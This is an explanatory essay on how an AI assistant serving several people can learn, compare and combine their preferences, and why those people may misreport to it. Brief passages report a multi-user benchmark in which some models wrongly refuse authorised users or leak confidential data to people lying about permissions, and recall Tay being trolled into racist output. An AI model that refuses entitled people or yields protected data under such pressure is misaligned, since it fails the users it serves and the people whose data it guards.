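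Hardly anyone will compare the same two things thirteen times. If Ben does, he may remember his first answer and repeat it, and then thirteen answers contain no more information than one. The proof assumes that each answer is independent of the others once the person's utilities are fixed. It also assumes that *β* is known and is the same for everyone, since otherwise a reliable chooser looks like someone with strong preferences. Existing datasets often have far too few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that in January 2024 Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

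An agent can get some of the same benefit by asking each person different questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) assumes that a few hidden features describe each item and that each person's scores depend smoothly on those features. If each answer is labeled with the person who gave it, the method can estimate individual scores from comparisons of only a small fraction of the items, because it learns the features from everyone's answers together. The estimates are only as good as the assumption about the features, so if Ben likes a village because he knows the baker, other people's answers won't help estimate his score for it.

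Extra answers from each person are useful only if the method keeps track of who gave them. Gölz and colleagues show that when each person makes two or more comparisons, their lower limit on the loss no longer applies to every possible method. It still applies to Borda count and many other standard rules, which use only the number of times each option beat each of the others.

### Three options at a time

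Comparisons between two options also don't show which tastes go together. Suppose a company offers trips to two beach resorts and a city. In one population, how much each person likes one resort is independent of how much she likes the other. In a second, anyone who likes one resort likes the other almost as much. In both populations, the answers to every pairwise question could split evenly. But if people choose their favorite of all three, each option gets a third of the choices in the first population. In the second, the city gets about half and each resort about a quarter, because people who prefer the beach split between the two resorts.

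*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general for the correlated probit model, in which people's utilities follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit pairwise comparisons pooled across people, even when the number of comparisons is unlimited. If people choose the best of three options instead, their choices determine the pattern uniquely, apart from the choice of zero and scale. The reason is similar to the one for repeated questions. Someone who picks the city out of three options has compared it with both resorts at once.

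An assistant that doesn't know the correlations can't use Ana's refusal of one beach resort to predict her view of the other. Not knowing them also limits attempts to detect disagreement without labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible utilities to each option instead of a single number, so that a wide range suggests hidden context. They tested the idea on a public dataset in which some people had compared a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without giving the method labels for the two groups. One version attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the answers when fitted to the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated a mix of two standards. But this version assumes that the utilities of different options vary independently,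 which pairwise data can't confirm. A wide range can help a developer decide where to start recording who answered, but it doesn't separate the people.

### When the assistant can label every answer

With only two principals, the simplest solution is to record who made each choice and fit a separate reward function to each person's choices. For larger groups, Shirali and colleagues similarly suggest learning a reward function for each type of user and then averaging them, which requires training and storing several models.

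Shirali and colleagues also found a way to learn the average directly, if every type of user answers every question. The method uses only the questions on which everyone agrees. Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the coast with the mountains many times. Under the exponential model with a *β* of 1, they both choose the mountains in 1.8% of rounds and both choose the coast in 0.7%. The ratio is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is exactly how much the mountains exceed the coast in the couple's total. But the method ignores the other 97.5% of rounds, where they disagree, while fitting each person separately uses all of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any direct method that reaches the right answer must discard the disagreements.

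Labels have to identify the person whose objective each action reflects. A login shows whose account was used, but Ben may have used Ana's laptop, or Ana may have booked something Ben asked for.

### Language models with several users

A language-model assistant gets its information mostly from conversation, where the label showing who said something is usually just a name in the text. Chat systems typically distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. They have no separate role for a second user, so software that serves a group puts everyone's messages into one user turn and writes each person's name before their message.

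*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle this by giving 26 of them the three tasks in its benchmark, Muses-Bench.

- Following instructions: several employees with different levels of authority send requests, and the model has to decide which to accept and then carry them out.
- Controlling access: the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must answer authorised people while refusing others, some of whom lie about their permissions.
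- Arranging a meeting: the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend, and it may have to ask people when they are free.

On the first task, nearly all models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. Some stronger models fell less, such as GPT-5.6 Sol (94% to 87%) and GLM-5.3 (94% to 91%). Confusion about who said what doesn't fully explain the drop. When Yang and colleagues gave four models only the requests of the person with the most authority, one at a time, two improved, one hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

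On the access task, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed protected information, but it scored only 60% for helping people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84% for helpfulness, but its privacy score fell from nearly 100% in the first round of conversation to 91% in the tenth.

The meeting task is closest to Ana and Ben's situation, because the model must learn something about each person before it can decide. In one version, the participants state their availability at the start (full disclosure). In the other, they reveal some of it only when asked (partial disclosure). GLM-5.3, the best model on this task, succeeded in 85% of cases with full disclosure and 75% with partial disclosure. For four models, the researchers also ran a control in which a single organiser spoke for everyone and answered from the same calendars.

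| Model | Participants speak, full | Participants speak, partial | One organiser, full | One organiser, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 59% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 57% | 94% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 71% | 90% | 86% |

The scheduling problem was the same in both conditions, but every model did much better with one organiser. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people was the main difficulty, more than gathering missing information. Some of the improvement may have come from the organiser only answering questions, whereas the participants also negotiated. Another language model played the participants, and replacing it with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 percentage points. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

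Muses-Bench tests whether a model can keep people's stated requests, permissions and calendars apart, not whether it can work out what each person wants. It fixes every user's utility function and weight in advance. In the meeting task, for example, all required participants count equally, and a time either fits their constraints or doesn't. Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with explicit policies and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being able to tell whether Ana values the mountains at 6 or at 2. To test that, a benchmark would have to give each simulated person a hidden utility function, let the model question them, and score its decision by those values.

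## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose the assistant has kept Ana's and Ben's choices apart and worked out each person's values correctly. It still can't add them up, because even a perfect record of someone's choices between lotteries doesn't determine the unit of their scale. If the assistant worked only for Ben, it could multiply all his values by 7 and would still book the city and take the same gambles for him. But once it adds his values to Ana's, the multiplier can change what it books.

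| Ben's values multiplied by | Coast | Mountains | City | Highest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 3 | Coast |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 6 | Mountains |
| 7 | 10 | 41 | 42 | City |

The coast wins for any factor below 0.8, the mountains between 0.8 and 6, and the city above 6. The choice of zero point doesn't change which option wins here, since adding 10 to each of Ben's values adds 10 to every sum.

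Giving everyone equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because "equal weight" has no meaning until someone has chosen the units. Multiplying Ben's values by 7 and then weighting both people equally is the same as leaving his values alone and giving him seven times Ana's weight. This problem applies to Shirali and colleagues, who call the average reward across types of user the natural target because any other weighting would treat people unequally. It also applies to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models from the choices of people who disagree, which aims at the sum of users' utilities.

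### Why choices never fix the factor

The economist Robbins (1932) argued that no observation could show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. Economists can find out which of two goods a person prefers by asking him or watching what he buys. But asking two people won't show whether one gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than the other gets from £2,000, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't help either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction.

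Robbins added that democracies assume people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He was happy to accept this as a convenient assumption but denied that it was a scientific finding. If someone claimed that members of their own caste enjoyed the same income ten times as much as others did, we could call the claim hateful but couldn't refute it.

Ana's sacrifices for Ben don't determine the factor either. If she gives up the coast for him, her choice shows how much weight she puts on his week, but that weight depends on both how much she cares about him and how much she thinks is at stake for him.

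Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we make such comparisons all the time. If he can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert, he gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To work out who that is, he imagines having each friend's tastes as well as their seat. He justifies this with a formula:

a person's utility = *V*(the person's situation, the person's characteristics)

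The characteristics include everything about a person's genes, education and experience that affects their tastes. *V* stands for the psychological laws that turn situations and characteristics into utility. These laws are the same for everybody, because anything that makes Ana differ from Ben is already among the characteristics. Harsanyi admits that we know little about *V* and will often be wrong, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful. He gives up only on unusual cases, such as whether admirers of some obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

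The main objection comes from the philosopher John Broome, who argues in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993) that a universal law about what causes preferences doesn't supply a universal scale. Suppose one version of *V* gives Ana utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for the three destinations and gives Ben 0, 5 and 6. A second version is identical except that it multiplies the utilities of anyone with Ben's characteristics by 7. Each version is a single function that applies to everyone, and both predict every choice that Ana and Ben will ever make. Yet adding up the utilities sends the couple to the mountains under the first version and to the city under the second.

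Imagining oneself as the other person doesn't settle how to compare people's utilities either. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's character and pay, than a financial adviser with an adviser's character and pay. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite, and he thinks neither is mistaken, because they value different things. If Ana and Ben each imagined both lives and disagreed in this way, someone would still have to combine their judgments, which is the problem they started with.

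Broome is sure that we can compare how well off people are, and denies only that preferences can be the basis for the comparison. A defender of Harsanyi could accept this and say that *V* describes satisfaction itself, but evidence for such laws would have to come from something other than choices. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. If that is the unit for everyone, a person who notices finer differences counts for more, and it isn't obvious that she should. Because a happiness scale measures welfare, it would also miss Ana's wish to send her holiday money to a flood appeal.

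Later philosophers have tried to repair Harsanyi's method. Matthew Adler, for example, asks the observer to rank outcomes out of sympathy for Ben, without imagining that she is Ben. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, concludes that this proposal can compare people only by order, not by strength.

So Harsanyi has not shown that there is one correct factor for an assistant to find. His everyday comparisons may still be good enough for choosing a holiday. The mountains win for any factor from 0.8 to 6, and someone who knows the couple well could probably say whether Ben's stake is in that range. The method is least reliable when the principals are strangers from different cultures and a small change in the factor would change the result.

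### Caring more or choosing more carefully

Another approach measures how strongly people feel by how consistently they choose. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) interprets the difference in utility between two options as the intensity of a preference. The larger the difference, the less likely the person is to pick the worse option by mistake. This is a reasonable way to compare one person's preferences with one another, but comparing two people's preferences requires a further assumption.

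Suppose Ana and Ben each choose many times between the coast and the mountains. Ana picks the coast 88% of the time, and Ben picks the mountains 73% of the time. In the exponential model, the log-odds of picking one option over the other equal the difference in their utilities multiplied by *β*, which measures how reliably the person chooses. The log-odds are about 2 for Ana picking the coast and 1 for Ben picking the mountains, but many combinations of *β* and utility difference give those figures.

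| Ana's *β* | Ana's preference for the coast | Ben's *β* | Ben's preference for the mountains | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Coast |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Mountains |

Ana may care twice as much as Ben, care the same amount but choose less noisily, or care half as much but choose far less noisily. More choices of the same kind won't show which is true, because all three possibilities predict the same percentages.

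Many methods set *β* to the same number for everyone, which lowers the weight of people who choose carelessly. Suppose Ben books on his phone while watching television, and his true *β* is 0.5. An assistant that assumes a *β* of 1 will infer values of 0, 2.5 and 3 for him instead of 0, 5 and 6. This halves his values, so the assistant books the coast. A person who answers in a second language, or at the end of a long shift, could lose influence in the same way.

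The assistant could try to measure Ben's reliability separately, for instance by seeing how often he finds the cheapest of several identical tickets. It would then have to assume that he takes the same care over holidays. People may also take more care over decisions that matter more to them. If so, correcting for Ana's greater consistency would remove some of the strength of feeling that the assistant is trying to measure.

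Asking for numbers directly has a similar weakness. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), which concerns people who rate computer-written text, points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. If both rate every option, the second person's high scores raise all the averages equally, which doesn't affect how the options compare. But if different people rate different options, an option's average depends on who rated it. A person who uses the whole scale also has about ten times the influence of one who uses a tenth of it. It would help if everyone agreed on what the top and bottom of the scale mean. Raters in machine translation can do this by looking at a correct and an incorrect translation, but open-ended conversation and the choice of a holiday have no such reference points.

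### Setting the scale by rule

A designer can also choose the units by a fixed rule, called normalisation. Range normalisation gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Sum normalisation also gives the worst option 0, but scales each person's values to add up to 1. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana now values the coast, the mountains and the city at 1, 0.1 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 0.9.

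| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by range | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ben, by range | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total by range** | 1 | **1.1** | 0.9 |
| Ana, by sum | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Ben, by sum | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| **Total by sum** | **0.91** | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Range normalisation assumes that the gap between the best and the worst option matters equally to everyone. If Ben would be almost equally happy anywhere, the rule scales up his slight preferences to count as much as Ana's strong ones. Sum normalisation assumes that everyone's average gain over their worst option, across all options, is the same. It therefore favours Ana, who likes only one place, over Ben, who likes two and has to split his total between them. That would be right if people with narrow tastes felt more strongly about their favourites, but we can't tell from Ana's and Ben's choices whether they do.

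Both rules also depend on which options are on the list. With the couple's original values of 10, 6 and 0 for Ana and 0, 5 and 6 for Ben, both rules choose the mountains. If the assistant lists three equally good city hotels instead of one, Ben's total rises from 11 to 23, so each of his values counts for less than half as much under sum normalisation, and the coast wins. Range normalisation isn't affected by the extra hotels, but adding an option that neither of them would choose can change its result. If the list includes a camping trip that Ana values at 0 and Ben at -10, Ben's range grows from 6 to 16 and the coast wins again.

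A designer could fix the endpoints using a standard set of outcomes that stays the same whatever options are available. This stops irrelevant options from changing the result, but it still assumes that the endpoints matter equally to everyone. According to Gandjour, Ruth Weintraub made this objection to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who had argued that we already compare people's minds whenever we interpret what they do. Weintraub replied that interpreting people only leads us to place their utilities in the same interval, which doesn't show how intense those utilities are.

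Even a technical choice, such as how to scale each person's weights, can imply a comparison between people. Zilberstein and colleagues, who learned how much weight people put on six goals for heart transplants, sometimes scale a person's weights to add up to 1 and sometimes scale their squares to add up to 1. Both versions describe the same preferences for one person, but they can lead to different decisions when an agent adds up two people's utilities. Suppose one hotel scores 8 for quiet and 1 for price, and another scores 5 for quiet and 9 for price. Ana cares only about quiet, and Ben cares equally about both. If the weights add up to 1, Ana prefers the quiet hotel by 3 and Ben prefers the cheaper one by 2.5, so the agent chooses the quiet one. If the squares add up to 1, Ana's preference is still 3 but Ben's rises to about 3.5, so the agent chooses the cheaper one.

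*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) concludes that a planner who imposes a scale can't meaningfully claim to maximise average utility. It recommends a weighted sum, with weights that the planner may base partly on a judgment of how strongly people feel. For Ana and Ben, the factor would then be treated as a decision about how much each of them counts, and they could see and dispute that decision.

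### A robot that several people operate

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues studied how these difficulties affect learning, using a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among several levers, or arms, with different rewards. In their version, each arm gives each person a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which that person knows and the robot doesn't. In each round, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets one person pull one. It sees which arm the person pulls but not the reward. The robot tries to maximise the average of everyone's rewards, and its regret is how far the total falls short of what pulling the best arm in every round would have earned.

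The model puts people on one scale by assuming that each person's rewards across all the arms add up to 1, and that everyone follows the exponential model with the same *β*. The first assumption is sum normalisation without the requirement that the worst option be 0. It isn't enough without the second, because people with different rewards can choose identically if their *β* differs. A person with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 and a *β* of 1 picks her favourite 69% of the time, and so does a person with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and a *β* of 4.

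Fickinger and colleagues then let *β* grow without limit, so that people choose perfectly. The robot watches people for a while, then commits to one arm. With one person, its regret is zero, because she always pulls her favourite and the robot copies her. With several people, some rewards make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

For example, Ana always pulls the coast and Ben always pulls the city, whichever of these two sets of rewards is true.

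| | Coast | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, with a good compromise | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Ben, with a good compromise | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| **Average** | 0.31 | **0.41** | 0.27 |
| Ana, without one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, without one | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The robot loses about 0.1 in every round if it commits to the coast when there is a good compromise, and nearly 0.3 if it commits to the mountains when there isn't one. Watching for longer doesn't help, because nobody ever pulls the mountains. This result assumes people never make mistakes. With a known, finite *β*, Ana would sometimes pull the mountains, and the robot could learn from how often she did.

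The same paper offers a partial remedy, which is also designed to give people no reason to misreport their rankings. When a person picks an arm, the robot pulls it only if she hasn't picked it before. To get anything more, she has to pick her next favourite, so she gradually reveals her whole ranking. With *M* arms, the best possible average reward is then at most on the order of √(*M* log *M*) times what the robot achieves. This limit grows with the number of arms, so a robot that knows only rankings can still do badly when there are many. The limit also relies on the equal totals. Without them, one person could have a thousand times as much at stake as everyone else and still have the same ranking.

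### Rules that need less

A rule that doesn't add up utilities may not need a common unit. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) classifies utilities by whether they let us compare levels between people, units, both, or neither. Comparing levels shows who is worse off, and comparing units shows who gains more from a change.

| Rule | What the agent must learn about each person | What it must compare between people |
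|---|---|---|
| Reject any option that everyone finds worse than another | Ranking | Nothing |
| Hold a vote | Ranking, or only the favourite | Nothing |
| Maximise the product of people's gains over a fallback | Size of each gain relative to the others | Nothing |
| Help whoever would be worst off | Level of utility from each option | Levels |
| Maximise the sum | Differences between options | Units |

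The last two rows have opposite weaknesses. Harsanyi explains that a sum needs comparable differences but not comparable levels, while a rule that favours the worst-off person needs comparable levels but not comparable differences. Adding 10 to all of Ben's original values doesn't change which option has the highest sum. But Ana is then worse off than Ben in the mountains (6) and the city (0), and both get 10 at the coast, so a rule that favours the worst-off person switches from the mountains to the coast.

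Multiplying the gains avoids both problems, provided the agent knows what happens if the principals can't agree. Suppose they would then stay at home, which Ana likes exactly as much as the city and Ben as much as the coast. The products are 0 for the coast, 30 for the mountains and 0 for the city. Multiplying Ben's values by 7 raises the 30 to 210 and leaves the order unchanged. The rule still isn't neutral, because a person who doesn't mind staying at home has less to gain from an agreement, and if the other person's wishes are very strong, the rule will favour those wishes less than a sum might.

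Voting needs the least knowledge, but it can miss a good compromise. If Ana and Ben each vote for their favourite and toss a coin to break the tie, Ana's expected utility is 5 and Ben's is 3. Both would prefer a guaranteed week in the mountains, which is worth 6 to her and 5 to him. The assistant can discover this without comparing Ana's units with Ben's, but it has to know how much each of them values the mountains on their own scale.

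## Why principals may misreport what they want

If the assistant works only for Ana, she has good reason to tell it the truth. It will book the option that is best according to her report, so a true report gets her the coast, and no false report could get her anything better. Once the assistant also works for Ben, it maximises a total that includes his values, so Ana may do better by misleading it.

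### A lie that changes the booking

Suppose Ana and Ben each report a value from 0 to 10 for every destination. The assistant books the destination with the highest total and breaks ties at random. Ana works out this rule and reports 0 for the mountains instead of her true value of 6.

| Ana reports (coast, mountains, city) | Ben reports | Totals | Booking | True value to Ana | True value to Ben |
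|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (honest) | 0, 5, 6 (honest) | 10, 11, 6 | Mountains | 6 | 5 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 6 (honest) | 10, 5, 6 | Coast | 10 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | Random | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 10 | Mountains | 6 | 5 |

Ana gains 4 from the lie and Ben loses 5, so the couple's true total falls from 11 to 10. Any report below 5 for the mountains would have worked as well. Ana may decide not to lie because she cares about Ben's week, but only if her caring factor is above 0.8.

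If Ben expects the lie, his best reply is to report 10 for both the mountains and the city, which makes a three-way tie. Ana likes that less than a guaranteed week in the mountains, so she now does better to report 1 for the mountains, and they win again. The assistant makes the right booking from two false reports, but only because Ana and Ben each guessed what the other would do. If Ana had reported 5, 6 and 3, Ben's two tens would have been a poor choice, because he could have got the city by reporting 10 for it and 0 for the mountains.

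*Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a neutral technical term for this kind of misreporting. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Gibbard's theorems

A better rule for combining reports won't solve the problem in general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for what he called game forms, which specify what each person can do and what outcome follows, but not what anyone wants. Ballots and numerical ratings both fit this description.

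The theorem applies when at least three outcomes are possible, people may have any preferences over them, and chance plays no part. Then either one person can dictate the outcome, or someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for voting rules in 1975. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two options, where voting for the option you like less can never help you.

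Adding chance helps a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof scheme for turning people's rankings into probabilities over the options is a lottery over two kinds of rule. A unilateral rule lets only one person affect the outcome, and a duple rule limits the outcome to a fixed pair of options. For example, the assistant could toss a coin and book either Ana's favourite or Ben's, or draw two destinations at random and hold a vote between them. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis from rankings to game forms with any finite set of strategies.

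These schemes can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Ana and Ben, for example, would both rather have a guaranteed week in the mountains than the coin toss. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that any strategyproof scheme that never misses such a compromise must make one person a dictator.

However, the theorems show only that some people with some preferences could gain by lying if they knew enough about the others. They don't show how often people can gain this way, or how much.

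### Demonstrations as votes

An assistant that watches people instead of asking them faces the same problem. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's 1978 theorem to a model they call a multi-principal assistance game. In their model, a robot watches one demonstration from each person and then tries to maximise the sum of the people's true rewards. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, actions and steps. The robot turns the demonstrations into a policy, which it follows in the same environment. Each person chooses the demonstration that leads the robot to do what she wants.

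There are only finitely many possible demonstrations, so the robot's method is a finite game form whose outcomes are lotteries over what the robot does. If each person's best demonstration never depends on what the others demonstrate, the method must be a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

One might hope that people would find it too hard to work out a misleading demonstration. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can do it quickly for feature matching, a widely used family of methods. The robot describes behaviour by counts of certain features, such as days on the beach, and fits a single reward function to everyone's demonstrations. The resulting policy reproduces the average counts. A person who knows what the others will demonstrate can therefore aim for:

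her demonstrated counts = number of people × her ideal counts - the sum of the others' counts

Suppose Ana wants to spend 6 days of a ten-day trip on the beach and Ben wants to spend 2. If both demonstrate this honestly, the robot averages the two and plans 4. If Ana instead spends all 10 days on the beach, the average rises to 6, which is what she wants. If Ben expects this, he can avoid the beach altogether and bring the average down to 5.

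When the person cannot produce the ideal counts, she looks for the closest demonstration she can give. This is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

In July 2020, Fickinger and colleagues described a test of whether a person can gain by misleading the agent, using two simulated people on a 5 by 6 grid. The second person valued two of the grid's three features. That person did best by demonstrating honestly when the first person valued one of the same features, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first valued only the third feature. Two cases are too few to show how common such incentives are, but it makes sense that people have less reason to lie when their aims overlap.

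As a real example, the December paper cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

### When a demonstration has consequences

Ana's ten days on the beach would have a cost if she had to live through them. Fickinger and colleagues use this to escape Gibbard's theorem. They suppose that each person also gets a reward from her own demonstration:

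payoff = *w* × reward from her own demonstration + expected reward from what the robot does afterwards

The weight *w* measures how much a demonstration matters to the person compared with the robot's later behaviour. The paper calls this weight *β*, but it is unrelated to the *β* in the exponential choice model, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people get enough of their reward through their own actions.

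The paper states that if all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, people have a dominant strategy under every mechanism once *w* is greater than *M*. When a demonstration is a single choice, this follows because anyone who demonstrates something other than her favourite loses at least *w* and can gain at most *M* by misleading the robot. For rewards that aren't whole numbers, the condition becomes *w* > *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. The paper defines *M* as the largest reward for one step. With several steps, the gain from misleading the robot can add up, so this argument works only if *M* is the largest total reward.

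For Ana and Ben, *M* is 10 and *γ* is 1, the gap between Ben's 6 and 5, so the condition requires a watched trip to matter more than ten times as much as the trip the assistant books. Several watched trips can replace the one important trip. In the July paper, a robot watches each person choose repeatedly, takes the option they chose most often as their vote, and then acts once. To change their vote, a person has to lie in about half of their choices. By the paper's formula, Ana and Ben would have no reason to lie if the assistant watched a little over 20 trips by each of them.

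A smaller weight still helps. Suppose Ana, Ben and Ben's sister vote on where to go together, and a tie is broken at random. Ben votes for the city and his sister votes for the mountains. Ana's values, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.625 for the coast, 0.375 for the mountains and 0 for the city. If she votes for the coast, the three-way tie gives her an expected value of 0.33. If she votes for the mountains, they win and she gets 0.375, so she lies. Now suppose she must also take her own trip to the place she votes for, and it matters as much to her as the joint trip. Across both trips, honesty gives her an expected total of 0.96, while lying gives her 0.75.

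The December paper calculates that, in votes with three people and three options, one third of all possible sets of values give someone a reason to vote strategically if voting has no consequences of its own. With a weight of 1, the share falls to one ninth. The July version instead gave one ninth as the size of the reduction, but working through the geometry confirms the December figures.

Collegial mechanisms are well suited to an assistant that learns from people's own bookings, especially bookings made before they knew it was watching. They don't help with questionnaires, where people lose nothing by answering falsely. The deterrent to misreporting also weakens as the agent does more. If it will book Ana and Ben's holidays for the next thirty years, a few dull weekends at the start are a small loss compared with what either could gain by misleading it.

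Honest demonstrations may also reveal too little, since people who always choose their favourites never show how much they like a compromise. Fickinger and colleagues therefore also proposed a mechanism in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't made it before, so that she reveals her whole ranking.

### Strategic answers in training data

People who compare a language model's answers usually face no penalty for a misleading choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these people, called labellers, try to steer the model towards their own preferences. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants to maximise the labellers' average reward.

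Their simplest example can be told as a choice between two hotels. The first scores 0.5 for quiet and 0.5 for cheapness, and the second scores 0.75 for quiet and 0 for cheapness. Ana cares only about quiet and Ben only about cheapness, so an assistant that maximizes their combined score should book the first hotel, which totals 1 against 0.75. But if Ana answers every comparison as though she disliked cheapness as much as she likes quiet, the first hotel's total falls to 0.5 while the second's stays at 0.75, and the assistant books the second. A similar lie also works when the method instead helps whoever is worst off.

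One labeller can do far more damage than this. Suppose the option she slightly prefers has a feature nobody cares about, such as a blue lobby. She can make the method choose that option by pretending to care intensely about blue lobbies, even if the option is almost worthless to everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case such misreporting destroys nearly all the achievable benefit, however many comparisons the developer collects.

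But with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can also lose at least (*k* - 1)/*k* of the best possible average reward. With ten labellers, it may achieve only a tenth of that reward. The proof converts elections into training problems, so a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule. Such a rule might be a dictatorship, by Gibbard's and Satterthwaite's results. It would then follow one labeller's first choice even when her second choice was almost as good for her and was everyone else's favourite.

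To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians.

1. The method estimates each labeller's weight on every feature from her comparisons, along with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the labellers' weights.
3. It evaluates each policy by the lowest value that is consistent with the margins of error, and chooses the policy with the highest such value.

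If five labellers give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3, and it stays 3 even if the last labeller claims 500. She can change it only by claiming less than 3, which moves it further from the 5 she wants.

The method assumes that the developer can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then pushes every feature as far as it will go in the direction of its median weight, so the labellers are in effect voting on whether there should be more or less of each feature. A list of real hotels doesn't satisfy this assumption, because there may be no hotel that is quiet, cheap and central.

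If the assumption holds, the limit on what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Her remaining incentive to lie comes from errors in estimating her weights. The policy also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided each labeller makes enough comparisons and they cover the relevant options.

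That convergence depends on the median being close to the average, which it may not be when a minority has strong preferences. In the earlier example with 80 customers who don't care about wheelchair access and 20 who need it, the median weight on access is zero, and asking more customers in the same proportions won't change it. The method also doesn't help a couple much, since the median of two numbers is normally their average, which either person can shift by exaggerating.

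Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for a model that faces many separate choices between two answers. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can settle each choice by a vote, and nobody gains by exaggerating because only the direction of each vote counts. They also show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to such a rule. When labellers always pick the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of questions as in training, the model affects everyone's welfare as if a randomly drawn labeller decided each question.

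This seems to contradict *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, which warns that pooled training gives labellers a reason to misreport because it ranks options by Borda count. But that incentive depends on how the developer uses the result. If the model picks the top-ranked of many options, a labeller who likes A best and B second can help A by choosing worse answers over B. If the model only chooses between two answers, with probabilities that match the votes, misreporting this way does nothing for A and makes the model choose those worse answers over B more often.

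Letting a random labeller decide can be arbitrarily bad on average, for instance when most people slightly prefer an answer that badly hurts a few. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found it limited in all four. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random, but this also happened when the model maximised total welfare.

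### Payments, restricted preferences and checks

Economists often prevent misreporting by charging people for the harm their reports do to others. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person pays the difference between what the others would have got without her and what they get with her. Suppose each unit of value is worth $100 to both Ana and Ben. If Ana reports honestly, they go to the mountains, which are worth 5 to Ben. Without her, he would go to the city, which is worth 6 to him, so she pays $100. If she lies and gets the coast, Ben gets nothing and she pays $600. After the payment, she is left with $500 of value if she is honest and $400 if she lies.

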